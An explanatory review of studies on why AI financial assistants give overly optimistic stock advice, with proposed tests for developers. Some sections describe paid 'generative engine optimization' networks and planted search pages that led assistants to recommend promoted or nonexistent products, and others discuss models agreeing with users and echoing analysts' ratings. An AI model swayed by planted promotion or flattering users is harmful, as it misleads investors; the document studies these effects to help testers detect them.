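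All 19 models agreed with the analyst less often when the rating was missing, by between 6 and 21 percentage points. GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst on 12.6% of reports without the rating and 5.4% with it, so stating the rating removed more than half of the disagreements. The proportion was similar for GPT-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Stating the analyst's rating therefore moves models' ratings towards it, much as starting from the consensus moved earnings forecasts into the analysts' range.

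High agreement means less when most ratings are the same. A model that always answered "bullish" would agree with these analysts on 72.3% of reports. Two of the smaller models agreed less often than that when the rating was missing.

False ratings are a better test of copying, because a model that ignored them would seldom match them. If the false rating was equally likely to be either of the two wrong ones, GPT-5 would have matched it by coincidence in about half of its disagreements with the analyst, or about 6% of reports. It actually matched the false rating 33.5% of the time. Hu and Zhao report an average of approximately 30% across models, but the figures they list average 38%.

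Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B appeared to follow true ratings almost equally often, but Mistral also followed false ratings in most cases, while Gemma rarely did. A tester who compared only the first two versions would miss this difference. Gemma may use a stated rating to settle close calls but disregard one that contradicts the rest of the report. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Hu and Zhao found no strong link between a model's size and how often it adopted false ratings.

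These results are better evidence about copying than about optimism. Most of the true ratings were bullish, so most of the false ones had to be lower. If Hu and Zhao chose evenly between the two wrong ratings, about 86% of the false ratings were less favourable than the original and 14% were more favourable. The test therefore mainly measures whether a false rating can make a model's answer less favourable. To find out whether an assistant picks up unwarranted optimism, a tester should replace "hold" or "sell" with "buy" in some reports and score those cases separately.

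### A slanted argument or a correct reading

Much of the agreement remains after the rating is removed. This may be because the analyst chose facts and wording that favour a buy, which leaves the slant in the text. Or the model may have correctly identified the report's argument, since a report that argues for buying a share should be recognisable as one with or without the label.

One of Hu and Zhao's examples is a report on Bank of America that opens with a sentence giving a buy rating and a target price of $30. Without that sentence, the text still gives the target and the analyst's view that "the recent share price undervalues the franchise". Most readers could guess the rating from that, but Llama 3, a model from Meta, gave a different rating when the opening sentence was missing.

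The agreement scores also show the minimum share of companies that each model rated bullish without seeing the analyst's rating. Analysts rated 72.3% of the companies bullish, and GPT-5 disagreed with them on 12.6%. Even if all those disagreements were over companies that analysts rated bullish, GPT-5 would still have rated 59.7% of the companies bullish. The same calculation gives a minimum of 51.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet. So most of the lean towards "buy" remains after the rating is deleted, and developers could not fix the problem just by stripping ratings from the documents their assistant retrieves.

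Some evidence suggests that models recognise tone consistently. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models from different developers the question-and-answer sections of 1,946 earnings calls. The models ranked the calls by sentiment in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.85. On 250 of the calls, newer models from OpenAI and Google reached 0.92. Agreement on other qualities was much weaker, and the average correlation across all thirteen measures was 0.52.

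This makes it more plausible that a model that matches a report's missing rating has read the report's tone correctly. It isn't proof, because models can share a mistake, and earnings calls are a different kind of text from analyst reports. Boustanifar and Mansouri also found that averaging several models' scores made the ranking of calls more reliable than the level of the scores. So a model is a better guide to which of two reports is more bullish than to whether reports in general are too bullish.

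Both causes can lead to the same advice. Even if an assistant understands a slanted report, it passes on the slant when it presents the report's conclusion as an independent rating. To measure the report's influence, a tester can replace it with the company's own filing from the same date and ask for the rating again. A less bullish answer would suggest that some of the optimism came from the analyst's report, although companies also have reasons to describe themselves favourably.

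### What copying does to accuracy

Copying would matter less if the analysts were right. Hu and Zhao compared the ratings with each stock's return over the 60 trading days after the report, excluding the part explained by the market's movement. Within each year, they labelled the highest 30% of these returns bullish, the lowest 30% bearish and the middle 40% neutral. They counted a rating as accurate if it matched the label.

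Ratings that had nothing to do with returns would still match some labels by luck:

*expected accuracy = 0.3 × share rated bullish + 0.4 × share rated neutral + 0.3 × share rated bearish*

With the analysts' mix of ratings, this comes to 0.3 × 72.3% + 0.4 × 27.4% + 0.3 × 0.3%, or 32.7%. The analysts scored 33.1%, a difference well within chance for a sample of this size. When the report stated the rating, most models repeated nearly all of the analysts' ratings, so they inevitably scored about the same, between 32% and 34%. An assistant that always answered "neutral" would have scored 40%. No model's average reached that level, even after Hu and Zhao trained three of them to discount analysts' opinions.

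These scores do not show that analysts' ratings are worthless. Older studies tested whether stocks with better ratings went on to earn higher returns than stocks with worse ones. Hu and Zhao's measure requires an exact match among three categories, so it treats a buy on a stock that collapsed as no worse than a buy on one that did about average. The prompt also did not define "bullish" for the models as the top 30% over 60 trading days. Comparing the average returns of the stocks in each category would be more informative.

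When the rating was missing, the commercial models' accuracy rose by less than a percentage point, while several smaller models fell by about six points. Hu and Zhao take the falls as a sign that models depend on human opinion to do well, but a scoring error seems more likely than a real loss of that size. Gemma 7B's accuracy dropped to 26.7%, below the 30% it would get by always answering "bullish", yet it still agreed with analysts on 87.6% of reports. To fall that far behind the analysts, whose overall accuracy was only a third, it would have had to be wrong on nearly all the remaining reports while they were right on more than half of them.

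Hu and Zhao also tried filtering out opinions. They deleted every sentence containing a word marked as strongly subjective in a published list of several thousand words that signal subjective language. Accuracy rose from 33.6% to 34.2% for GPT-5, from 33.9% to 35.9% for GPT-4, and from 34.2% to 36.5% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba.

The filter may have made the models better at picking stocks, or only more cautious. Because neutral is the most common label, every extra ten percentage points of neutral answers adds one point of accuracy without any skill. GPT-4 would reach 35.9% by chance if 59% of its answers were neutral, and Qwen3-8B would reach 36.5% with 65%. The models could well give that many neutral answers when reading text without strong opinions. Counting the neutral answers would show which explanation is right.

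The filter deletes doubts as well as enthusiasm. The Oracle report was written when the company was about to take a stake in the video app TikTok. The filter removed the analyst's earlier fear that Oracle would buy a business with no strategic fit, and the doubt that the deal would make TikTok secure. It kept Oracle's annual revenue and the 15% rise in its shares that year. A filter meant to remove bias could therefore make some reports more favourable.

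### Warnings that drop out or stop counting

Many assistants summarise long documents before they form a rating, and warnings can disappear at that stage too. William Grieser, Anthony Cookson and two co-authors divide the errors in such summaries into omissions and injections, where a model adds something. They study both in four models' summaries of risk disclosures and earnings calls from S&P 500 companies between 2005 and 2024, as described by LeCompte (2026), in *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*.

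Lee and colleagues measured how summarizing a document affects the rating a model gives. They took 300 management discussions from the quarterly filings of large US companies, had a model cut each to about 4% of its length, and asked two other models for a bullish, neutral or bearish view of the original and of the summary. The view changed in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7.0% when the models reread the original. For earnings calls, the figures were 24.9% and 5.7%.

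The summaries mostly kept the headline results and lost the qualifications. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers restored the missing qualifications to summaries that had changed a rating, the original rating returned in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of other omitted facts brought it back in 16% to 19%. Missing context therefore explains a good part of the changes, but far from all of them.

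On a Lockheed Martin earnings call, managers described the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned US missile-defence system, as fluid and said they could not yet quantify it. They also would not rule out further charges on older programmes. Two models' summaries of the call differed in how they presented these warnings, and a reader with only one summary could not tell what the other included.

A summary that drops qualifications can make the rating more bullish or more bearish, because qualifications can soften bad news as well as good. Lee and colleagues found that some models wrote summaries that raised ratings, while others wrote summaries that lowered them. A tester therefore has to measure the direction of the shift for the model that writes the summaries, which may not be the model that gives the advice.

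Telling the model to keep the comparisons and caveats needed to interpret each point reduced the share of changed ratings from 31.5% to 21.2%. A more elaborate method, in which an agent compared summaries from two models and checked their differences against the source, reduced it to 19.5%, but this was not a statistically significant improvement over the simpler instruction.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* found similar changes in summaries outside finance. Models altered the sentiment or framing of a text in 26.42% of summaries and gave too much weight to its beginning in 10.12%. People who read a positively framed summary of a product review were 32% more likely to buy the product than people who read the original. Giving too much weight to the beginning would be a particular problem for analyst reports like those in *Fin-Bias*, which open with the rating.

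A warning may not affect the model's judgement even when the model is given the whole document. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, wrote a risk disclosure for each of twelve US companies, such as the size of a legal settlement or a limit in a loan agreement. They compared the model's judgement when a filing contained the disclosure with its judgement when neutral text of equal length replaced it. They then lengthened the filing with unrelated material.

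In a filing of 2,000 tokens, the warning raised the probability of a "sell" by 3.2 percentage points. Its effect became indistinguishable from that of neutral text between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the model could still state the disclosed facts correctly for all twelve companies when asked, but those facts no longer affected its judgement. The same happened with real disclosures in twenty complete annual reports.

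Warnings stayed effective in longer texts when the model was better. With the largest open model, they still had an effect of 3.4 points at 128,000 tokens. The reports in *Fin-Bias* are probably short enough for a warning to work, but an annual report or a large set of retrieved documents may be far too long.

Liu and Liu also tested several remedies. Giving the model more time to reason did not help, and repeating the warning word for word near the question did little. Summarising the filing in chunks removed the warning's effect even in the shortest filings, because the summaries left the warning out. Restating the relevant facts in a structured form immediately before the model gave its judgement did work. At 128,000 tokens, this raised the warning's effect to 8.5 points, more than twice its effect in the short filing, so the restatement may give the warning too much weight.

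An assistant can thus mention a risk without letting it affect its rating. To test for this, researchers can delete the warning from the source, just as they can delete the analyst's rating, and see whether the assistant's rating changes. If the probability of a "sell" is the same with and without a warning about a serious risk, the assistant's list of risks is no evidence that its advice is balanced.

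## Checking which stocks an assistant names, and whether publicity or promotion drives the choice

In the tests so far, the tester chose the stock and the assistant judged it. But many users ask which shares to buy, which leaves the choice of companies to the assistant. That choice can make its advice too optimistic even if it would rate each company fairly. The assistant can only name companies that appear in its training text or the pages it retrieves, and some appear far more often than others. Companies get more coverage when they grow large or their shares rise sharply, so a list of the most familiar names will include many past winners. Analysts' choice of which companies to cover biases their ratings upwards in a similar way.

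CFA Institute's *Attention Bias in AI-Driven Investing* (2026) argues that models may favour stocks that belong to large companies, are in technology or finance, trade heavily, or are popular online. A small industrial company with improving margins might get a cautious answer because few people write about it, while a famous technology company might get an enthusiastic one even when its shares are expensive. The article is an opinion piece that draws on earlier research and contains no new measurements.

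To detect this problem, a tester has to record which companies the assistant names and how much money it puts into each, compare the result with the market as a whole, and then track how the stocks perform. Counting buy ratings can't detect it, because every stock on a list of suggested purchases is a buy.

### Portfolios recorded day by day

In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) recorded several models' recommendations every day, before the returns existed. According to a summary by the research library Altiorem, collection began in August 2025 and covered versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In one type of prompt, the researchers asked for a portfolio that would beat a market index over the next year. In another, they asked the model to manage an existing portfolio.

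The portfolios were narrow. ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about twenty stocks and put 18% to 20% of the money into the chip maker Nvidia. Gemini's portfolios held a median of 4.5 stocks. On average, semiconductor companies made up 40.9% of the portfolios, and ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026) notes that many sectors did not appear. The models favoured large companies, companies whose shares had risen over the previous year, and companies with a high share price relative to their net assets.

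The recommended companies averaged 156,800 news articles each, compared with 16,500 for the average company in the database. Carlin and colleagues conclude that media attention is the main reason the models chose them. The association is strong, but causation is harder to show because a company that grows large and profitable will attract both coverage and recommendations. A tester could better isolate the effect of coverage by pairing companies of similar size, industry, valuation and recent return, where one gets much more coverage than the other, and counting how often the assistant names each.

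Over six months, the portfolios beat the S&P 500 by 1.748 percentage points. When the researchers compared each stock with others of similar size, valuation and past-year return, the advantage shrank to 0.644 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The portfolios were also riskier than the index. Their average beta was 1.6, so they tended to move 1.6% for every 1% move in the market. If the market rises by 5%, such a portfolio should gain about 8% without any skill in picking stocks.

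The chosen stocks did about as well as similar stocks, so their returns do not clearly show that the selection was too optimistic. The clearer drawback for the user was the risk of holding so few companies, most of them exposed to the same industry. Returns can depend heavily on a few stocks. In Zhang's record, a trading rule built on the models' calls beat the Nasdaq-100, but most of its advantage came from two chip makers, Micron and AMD.

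### The same names in answer after answer

A narrow portfolio could be a sensible response to one particular request, so Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the request in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*. They wrote 16,200 prompts that combined different budgets, investment periods, risk tolerances, market conditions and investment categories, leaving out some of these details as real users do. They put each prompt five times to seven models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, for a total of 567,000 queries about stocks, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies, savings accounts and mixed portfolios.

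They measured concentration with the Gini index, which economists also use for inequality of income:

*Gini index = Σ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n × Σ xᵢ)*

Here *n* is the number of different products the model named, sorted from least to most recommended, and *xᵢ* is how often it recommended product *i* or how much money it put into it. The index is 0 if every product got the same amount and close to 1 if a few got nearly everything. For money placed in stocks, the seven models averaged 0.95, the highest figure for any type of investment.

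The index ignores products the model never names. If a model recommends four stocks 1, 1, 1 and 97 times, the index is 0.72. If it recommends only the last stock, all 100 times, the index falls to 0, even though the recommendations are more concentrated. A high value doesn't prove bias either, since a fund that tracks the whole market puts much of its money into a few very large companies. A better check is to compare each company's share of the assistant's recommendations with its share of the market's total value.

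Microsoft was among the top three stocks for all seven models, and Apple was among the top two for six. Qwen-Plus, an Alibaba model, put 31.57% of its recommended stock investment into Apple. GPT-4o named about 3.5 stocks per answer and included Microsoft in roughly 83% of its answers. A user who rephrased the question or tried another assistant would often have seen the same companies.

The models had less in common further down their lists. Gemini 1.5 Flash named 278 different stocks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 2,961. The overlap between any two models' lists was at most 0.39, where 1 means identical lists. Four changes to the prompt, including an instruction to be fair, lowered the Gini index by only 0.02 on average. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the models favour famous companies because training text covers them heavily, but they did not test this.

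### Equal arguments for and against

If a model likes a company because of what it learned in training, the preference should remain when the evidence in the prompt is evenly balanced. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tested this on 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500 for the past five years. The experiment had three stages:

1. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling each stock. Every argument predicted a price change of exactly 5%.
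2. Six other models read a balanced set of these arguments and had to answer "buy" or "sell", with no option to hold. The researchers asked ten times per stock and shuffled the arguments each time.
3. The researchers took the groups of stocks on which a model had the strongest preference and gave it more, or stronger, arguments for the opposite answer.

They scored each preference by the gap between the two answers:

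*preference score = |number of buys − number of sells| / 10*

Eight buys and two sells give a score of 0.6. A model choosing buy or sell at random with equal odds would average about 0.25, because ten random choices seldom split evenly, so only scores well above 0.25 suggest a real preference.

| Model | Sector with highest score | Sector with lowest score | Largest quarter of companies | Smallest quarter |
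|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Energy, 0.96 | Consumer defensive, 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Technology, 0.84 | Basic materials, 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | Utilities, 0.65 | Consumer cyclical, 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Energy, 0.54 | Basic materials, 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | Energy, 0.48 | Communication services, 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 24B | Basic materials, 0.47 | Communication services, 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

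Scores varied more between models than between sectors, and no sector scored highest for every model. Scores were generally higher for larger companies, which Lee and colleagues interpret as a preference for those companies. But the formula drops the sign, so ten sells out of ten score 1, just as ten buys do. The scores therefore show that models had firmer views on larger companies, as expected if training text covers them more, but not whether those views were favourable. Averaging the buys minus the sells with the sign kept would show which they were. Even the smallest companies tested were in the S&P 500, so the test provides little evidence about companies that are small by ordinary standards.

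To measure investment style separately, the researchers paired a momentum argument (a recent trend will continue) with a contrarian one (it will reverse). They used each style to argue for buying as often as for selling. All six models sided more often with the contrarian argument, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them.

The tasks were different, which may explain why this seems to contradict the portfolios full of recent winners. A model asked to name stocks may list companies that are in the news because their shares have risen, yet still accept an argument that a particular share has risen too far. A tester who only asks for opinions on chosen stocks could therefore miss a preference for recent winners that appears when the assistant makes the list.

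In the third stage, models that received only contrary arguments changed their answer almost every time. They changed much less often when the prompt also contained an argument for their original view, even though contrary arguments were always in the majority. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, which had the strongest preferences, were the least likely to change their answers. The test of investment style used equal numbers of supporting and contrary arguments, but the contrary ones included larger predicted price changes. Even when the difference was ten percentage points, most models changed their answer less than 60% of the time.

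Some persistence is reasonable, because a model may have been trained on facts about a company that outweigh a few invented claims. But one example suggests a worse reason. A model that favoured Halliburton, an oil services company, was given one argument that the shares were worth 5% more and two that they were worth 5% less. It answered "buy" and cited only the favourable argument, not any other facts about the company.

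A model that favours selling can be just as hard to persuade to change its recommendation as one that favours buying. The test may work less well on newer models. Lee and colleagues point out that a model trained to reason step by step could simply add up the predicted price changes, so testers of current assistants may need to use arguments without numbers.

### When a preference for large companies is prudent

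An assistant that favors large, well-covered companies may be giving small investors good advice. These companies publish a lot of information that many people check, their shares are easy to sell, and they are less likely to fail suddenly than a company with one product and little cash. If an assistant has little reliable text about a small company, it is reasonable to leave that company out.

These are good reasons to own large companies, but not to own only four or five of them or to put 40% of the money into one industry. A fund that tracks a broad index also holds mostly large companies, and it spreads the risk much more widely. Popularity can also make shares expensive. In the portfolios that Carlin and colleagues recorded, the ratio of net assets to market value averaged 0.24, compared with 0.71 for all companies in the database. At those ratios, a dollar of net assets costs about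 $4.20 in the recorded portfolios and $1.40 across the database. A company's fame does not justify the higher price, though faster growth may.

The wording of the prompt also affects the answer. An index fund can't beat its own index, so asking for a portfolio that beats the market almost rules out the most diversified answer. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) studied the advice GPT-5.2 gave to households and found that following it would lead more people to hold diversified share funds, reduce their shareholdings as they age, and keep larger savings buffers. In the mixed portfolios in Zhi and colleagues' test, every model put the least money into cryptocurrencies, and Qwen-Plus put 65.22% into mutual funds.

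An assistant can therefore give cautious advice about a household's savings and still suggest a risky list of shares. A tester should ask about both household savings and which shares to buy, and report the results separately, because an average would hide the risk to users who ask for share picks.

### Text written to promote something

Publicity often results from a company's real success, but a company can also buy it. Businesses now sell "generative engine optimization", which means publishing material in the hope that assistants will retrieve and repeat it. This promotion comes from outside, and the assistant's operator may not know about it. An operator could also build promotion into the assistant, as in an experiment with a chatbot told to promote a fund.

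In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced one such business in China. They paid for two articles about a fictitious company, and the accounts that published them led to a network of 3,755 accounts on three platforms. They collected 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion. Among articles for lesser-known clients, 14% promoted financial services. The typical account on the main platform had nine followers, so the articles are very unlikely to have been meant for the platform's own readers.

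The researchers then asked nine Chinese and US assistants for recommendations in categories the network targeted. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. Counting every cited page that named a client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages were genuine coverage. In a second set of questions, 52% of answers named the network's client and 68% named a leading competitor.

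These figures show that promotional articles reach assistants, but not how much the articles change the answers. Clients that published more articles did not appear in answers more often, and some were already well known. Tang and colleagues describe stronger evidence from a Chinese consumer-rights television programme. In March 2026, the programme showed that one of these services had made major assistants recommend a product that did not exist, which genuine coverage could not have explained.

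The one detailed result on investment advice is more reassuring. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advisory firm that used the network was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that a regulator had penalised it. Promotion had not hidden this public record, but answers about a firm with no penalty on record could not include such a warning.

An experiment can measure the effect of promotion directly by adding promotional pages to some searches and not to others. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) did this with 13 models and 44 questions, a quarter of them about finance. Without the added pages, no model recommended the promoted products, most of which had invented names. With them, the share of answers recommending a promoted product ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

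Averaged over all the models and types of planted page, about 5% of finance answers recommended the promoted product, the lowest rate of the four subjects. The rate was 7% in health, 19% in law and 22% in consumer technology. However, among answers that did not recommend the product, those about finance moved the most towards it. The experiment guaranteed that the planted pages appeared in the search results, so the rates would be lower if assistants often failed to find such pages.

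Favourable material may also change a recommendation without changing the forecast behind it. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed irrelevant images to models and asked them to choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but had little effect on the models' estimates of the probability that the risky asset was good. Press releases may not have the same effect as images, but the result is a reason to record an assistant's recommendation as well as its forecast.

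Tests of financial misinformation cover a different problem. *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) asked 22 models whether 144 financial claims were true, including one that people on Facebook were giving away $750. The models did well on false claims and much worse on true ones, and they became more sceptical when the prompt described a private investor.

The good results on false claims are less impressive than they look, because 121 of the 144 claims were false. The study measured performance with F1, which combines the share of false claims a model found with the share of its "false" labels that were correct. All models scored above 0.85, but a model that called every claim false would have scored 0.91. Promotion can also mislead without making false claims. A press release can accurately report record sales and leave out the debt that paid for them, so a model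 that checks each sentence would find nothing wrong.

None of these experiments measured how press releases, advertising or paid promotion of listed shares affect stock recommendations. The results for invented products may not carry over, because a model's training already affects how it rates companies in its training data. To check a particular assistant, a tester can save a set of search results about several real companies, then add a genuine press release from one company to some copies and a neutral article about that company, with the same facts and length, to others. If the assistant recommends the company more often with the press release, the promotional wording has changed its advice.

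## Finding where the optimism comes from

An assistant may have learned its optimism from analysts, but at least four other causes could produce much the same advice. A developer needs to know the cause because different causes need different fixes. For example, removing analyst reports from the search results won't help if the optimism comes from post-training.

| Explanation | Why it is plausible | Result that would count against it |
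|---|---|---|
| Analyst research in the pretraining text | Analysts write much of the text about companies and seldom say "sell" | A model trained without analyst research is just as optimistic |
| Bad news missing from the training text | Many companies get little coverage in the model's main language | Supplying the missing news leaves the forecasts unchanged |
| Post-training that rewards pleasant answers | People who score answers may prefer encouraging ones | The model is just as optimistic before post-training |
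| Extrapolation of past gains | Share prices have risen in most years | The model is just as optimistic about stocks that have fallen |
| Slanted documents supplied by retrieval | Models often adopt a rating stated in a report | The optimism is unchanged when retrieval is switched off |

Several of these can be true of the same assistant.

### Analyst research in the training text

AI financial assistants may inherit analysts' optimism because their models learn to predict text in which buy ratings far outnumber sell ratings. Journalists also repeat these ratings, so many appear in that text more than once.

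Training on slanted text can change a model's investment choices. Zheng gave two versions of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, further training on invented financial news. The news for one version was modelled on 5,287 very positive real stories from 2023, and the news for the other on 4,713 very negative ones. Each version then chose repeatedly between a risky stock and a safe bond. The version trained on good news chose the stock 59% of the time, and the version trained on bad news chose it 34% of the time. On average, the first version also rated real headlines favourably, while the second rated them unfavourably.

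Invented restaurant reviews had a similar but smaller effect. The model trained on positive reviews chose the stock 51% of the time, compared with 42% for the one trained on negative reviews. Upbeat text of any kind may therefore make a model more bullish, in which case analyst research would be only one of many sources of optimism. Zheng also concentrated the slanted text in a short extra stage of training, whereas in pretraining, analyst research is probably a small part of the text, mixed with company filings, court reports and short sellers' attacks.

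Some earlier results are hard to explain by inheritance. Zhang's three models presumably learned from much of the same public text, yet they differed widely in how often they recommended selling. In the test by Li and colleagues, ChatGPT's forecasts were lower than the analysts'. GPT-4o was too optimistic about stocks it could not identify, so it can't have been recalling what analysts wrote about those companies. These results suggest that something else has a large effect, but they don't rule out inheritance, because a model could learn from analysts to expect gains in general and still be less optimistic than they are.

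### Bad news that never reached the model

The most thorough study of causes, *When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026), looks at missing news. It tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Each model received a company's name and ticker, with instructions to act as a professional analyst and not to search online. The model then forecast the share price and earnings per share for 31 December 2024, about six months after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and wrote a short description of the business.

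ChatGPT was more optimistic than DeepSeek in all three tasks. Its price forecasts were 2.42 yuan higher on average, or 12.5% of the average actual price. Its earnings forecasts were 0.40 yuan a share higher, or 68% of average actual earnings, and its descriptions were more positive. ChatGPT was also less accurate. Its average price error, ignoring the sign, was 12.3% larger than DeepSeek's, and its average earnings error was 67.8% larger.

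This compares the two models with each other, so any optimism they share cancels out, and it doesn't measure their optimism relative to actual results or to analysts. But the published averages allow a rough estimate of how far off each model was. The two models' price forecasts together averaged 20.76 yuan, with a gap of 2.42 yuan between them, so ChatGPT's must have averaged about 21.97 yuan and DeepSeek's about 19.55. The actual price averaged 19.28 yuan, so ChatGPT was about 14% too high and DeepSeek about 1% too high.

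The same calculation for earnings gives averages of about 1.17 yuan for ChatGPT and 0.77 for DeepSeek, compared with actual earnings of about 0.59. ChatGPT's forecasts were about twice what the companies earned, and DeepSeek's were about 30% too high. These estimates are rough, partly because a few extreme companies could distort the averages. But they suggest that both models' earnings forecasts were too optimistic, which could not be seen by comparing the models only with each other.

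Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to news that ChatGPT had not learned. Between June 2022 and June 2024, the average company in the sample appeared in 26.9 articles in a database of Chinese financial media and 1.7 in a database of US media. The Chinese coverage contained more negative articles than positive ones, while the US coverage was about evenly balanced. For each company, Cao and colleagues measured how one-sided the supply of bad news was:

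*negative-news gap = (Chinese negative articles − US negative articles) / (Chinese negative articles + US negative articles)*

The gap is +1 if all the negative articles appeared in Chinese media and −1 if they all appeared in US media. They calculated a positive-news gap the same way.

ChatGPT's price forecasts were roughly 3 yuan higher than DeepSeek's when nearly all the bad news was in Chinese media, but about 0.7 yuan lower when nearly all the good news was. If ChatGPT were more optimistic about every company, its forecasts would have been higher in both cases. Missing news can therefore make an assistant too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, and a developer can't predict the direction of the error without knowing which news is missing.

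Companies also listed in the US publish more in English and get more attention from US media. For them, the gap between the models was about 30% smaller for prices and 55% smaller for earnings.

In the most direct test, Cao and colleagues added the missing news to the prompt, giving both models summaries of all the Chinese articles about each company from the two years before the cutoff. The differences between the models were then no longer statistically significant. ChatGPT lowered its price forecasts by about 3.2 yuan and its earnings forecasts by about 0.38 yuan, while DeepSeek's barely changed, as one would expect if DeepSeek had already learned the news in training.

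Supplying the news removed the difference between the models, but apparently not all of their optimism. ChatGPT's earnings forecasts would then have averaged about 0.79 yuan and DeepSeek's would have stayed about the same, so both would still have been roughly a third too high. Missing news is a good explanation of why ChatGPT's forecasts were higher than DeepSeek's, but it does not explain why both were too high.

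The models' forecasts did not differ significantly for 5,844 US companies, whose news both had presumably learned. They also did not differ significantly for 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names, which suggests that ChatGPT does not simply respond to a Chinese name with a higher figure. However, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed in this second comparison, because the margin of error with 100 companies is about seven times as large as with nearly 5,000, other things being equal.

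Cao and colleagues also tried prompts in Mandarin, which shrank the gap in price forecasts by about a third. The gap persisted with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, and with a twelve-month horizon. Letting both models search the web reduced it by 78%, but a significant difference remained. An assistant with a search tool can therefore still miss bad news, perhaps because its searches return less relevant articles than those the researchers supplied.

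Bohui Zhang (2026), a finance professor who discussed *When LLMs Go Abroad* at a conference in Singapore, found the main evidence convincing but raised several objections. DeepSeek, the more accurate of the two models, still missed the actual share price by an average of 8.83 yuan, about 43% of the average forecast, so both models' forecasts are of little use to an investor. Bohui Zhang also asked how a model can forecast the earnings of a company that does not exist, and whether forecasts for real companies depend on company news as much as the explanation requires.

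Another objection is that ChatGPT may be more optimistic because it has had fewer Chinese users, whose conversations could have helped its developer correct it. This is less likely to be the main cause, because ChatGPT's optimism fell to DeepSeek's level in the test with added news, without any new training. The remaining objection, which is harder to answer, is that all the main results come from one forecast date and one US and one Chinese developer, so another pair of models might differ for other reasons.

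### Training that rewards pleasant answers

If the people who score a model's answers in post-training prefer encouraging ones, the model will learn to give encouraging answers. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, similarly says in Axios' *ChatGPT loves this bull market. Human investors are more cautious* (2025) that AI has a natural bias towards optimism, which makes it prone to agree with the person asking.

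A model that agrees with users can seem optimistic, because most people who ask about a share hope to buy it. A tester can separate agreement from optimism by asking about the same company as a hopeful buyer, a worried owner and someone who has bet that the price will fall. A model that mainly agrees with users will turn bearish for the third, while one that is optimistic in its own right will stay bullish.

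Liu and Kirshner (2024), in *The Futures Too Bright*, found evidence that GPT-4's optimism depends on the subject of the forecast. GPT-4 was far too positive when it forecast outcomes for individual people. The bias shrank when the researchers reframed the task so that the outcome no longer concerned a person. The data and conditions were the same both times, so neither missing information nor extrapolation alone can explain the change.

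Liu and Kirshner's other experiments suggest that the optimism comes partly from GPT-4's ability to build a positive story from written details. This fits the idea that post-training teaches a model to be kind about people, though GPT-4 could also have learned this in pretraining, from people's generous writing about each other. The study did not concern shares, but a tester could apply the idea to them by giving an assistant a company's accounts with and without a profile of its founder. If a profile with no useful information raises the forecast, the story has added optimism that the accounts do not support.

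Comparing a model before and after post-training is a more direct test. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, did this with eleven pairs of models. They wrote 60 scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam or a shop about to sell online, and asked separately for the percentage chance of success and of failure. They scored each pair of answers as follows:

*skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))*

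The researchers treat a positive skew as optimism. Post-training raised the skew in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15 to 41 points, and lowered it in all five pairs of Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points. They conclude that post-training determines the direction of the bias.

However, the skew does not measure optimism. It equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so a higher estimate of failure raises it just as much as a higher estimate of success. A model that gave both outcomes a 60% chance would score +20 without favouring either, while one that gave success 80% and failure 20% would score zero, even if the true chances were equal. Claude Haiku 4.5 counts as optimistic on this score, although in a smaller run it gave bad outcomes an average chance of 56.4% and good outcomes 49.8%.

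The results show that post-training can greatly change how a model answers questions about probability, and that its effect differs between developers. One could test whether it also makes models more optimistic by subtracting the chance of failure from the chance of success in the same answers, before and after post-training. Cho and Koshiyama have released the responses, so this would need no new experiment.

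### Extrapolation and retrieved text

Extrapolation can't fully explain GPT-4o's high return forecasts. They exceeded past returns by the most for the stocks with the weakest records, whereas a model that only extrapolated would become too pessimistic after a fall.

The tendency also varies between models. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, showed six models charts of computer-generated series and asked them to forecast the next values. Each value depended on the one before it:

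*xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ*

Here *μ* is a constant set to zero, *εₜ* is a random shock, and *ρ* is the share of the latest value that carries over to the next. If *ρ* is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 10. A model that behaves as if *ρ* were 0.6 will forecast 30.

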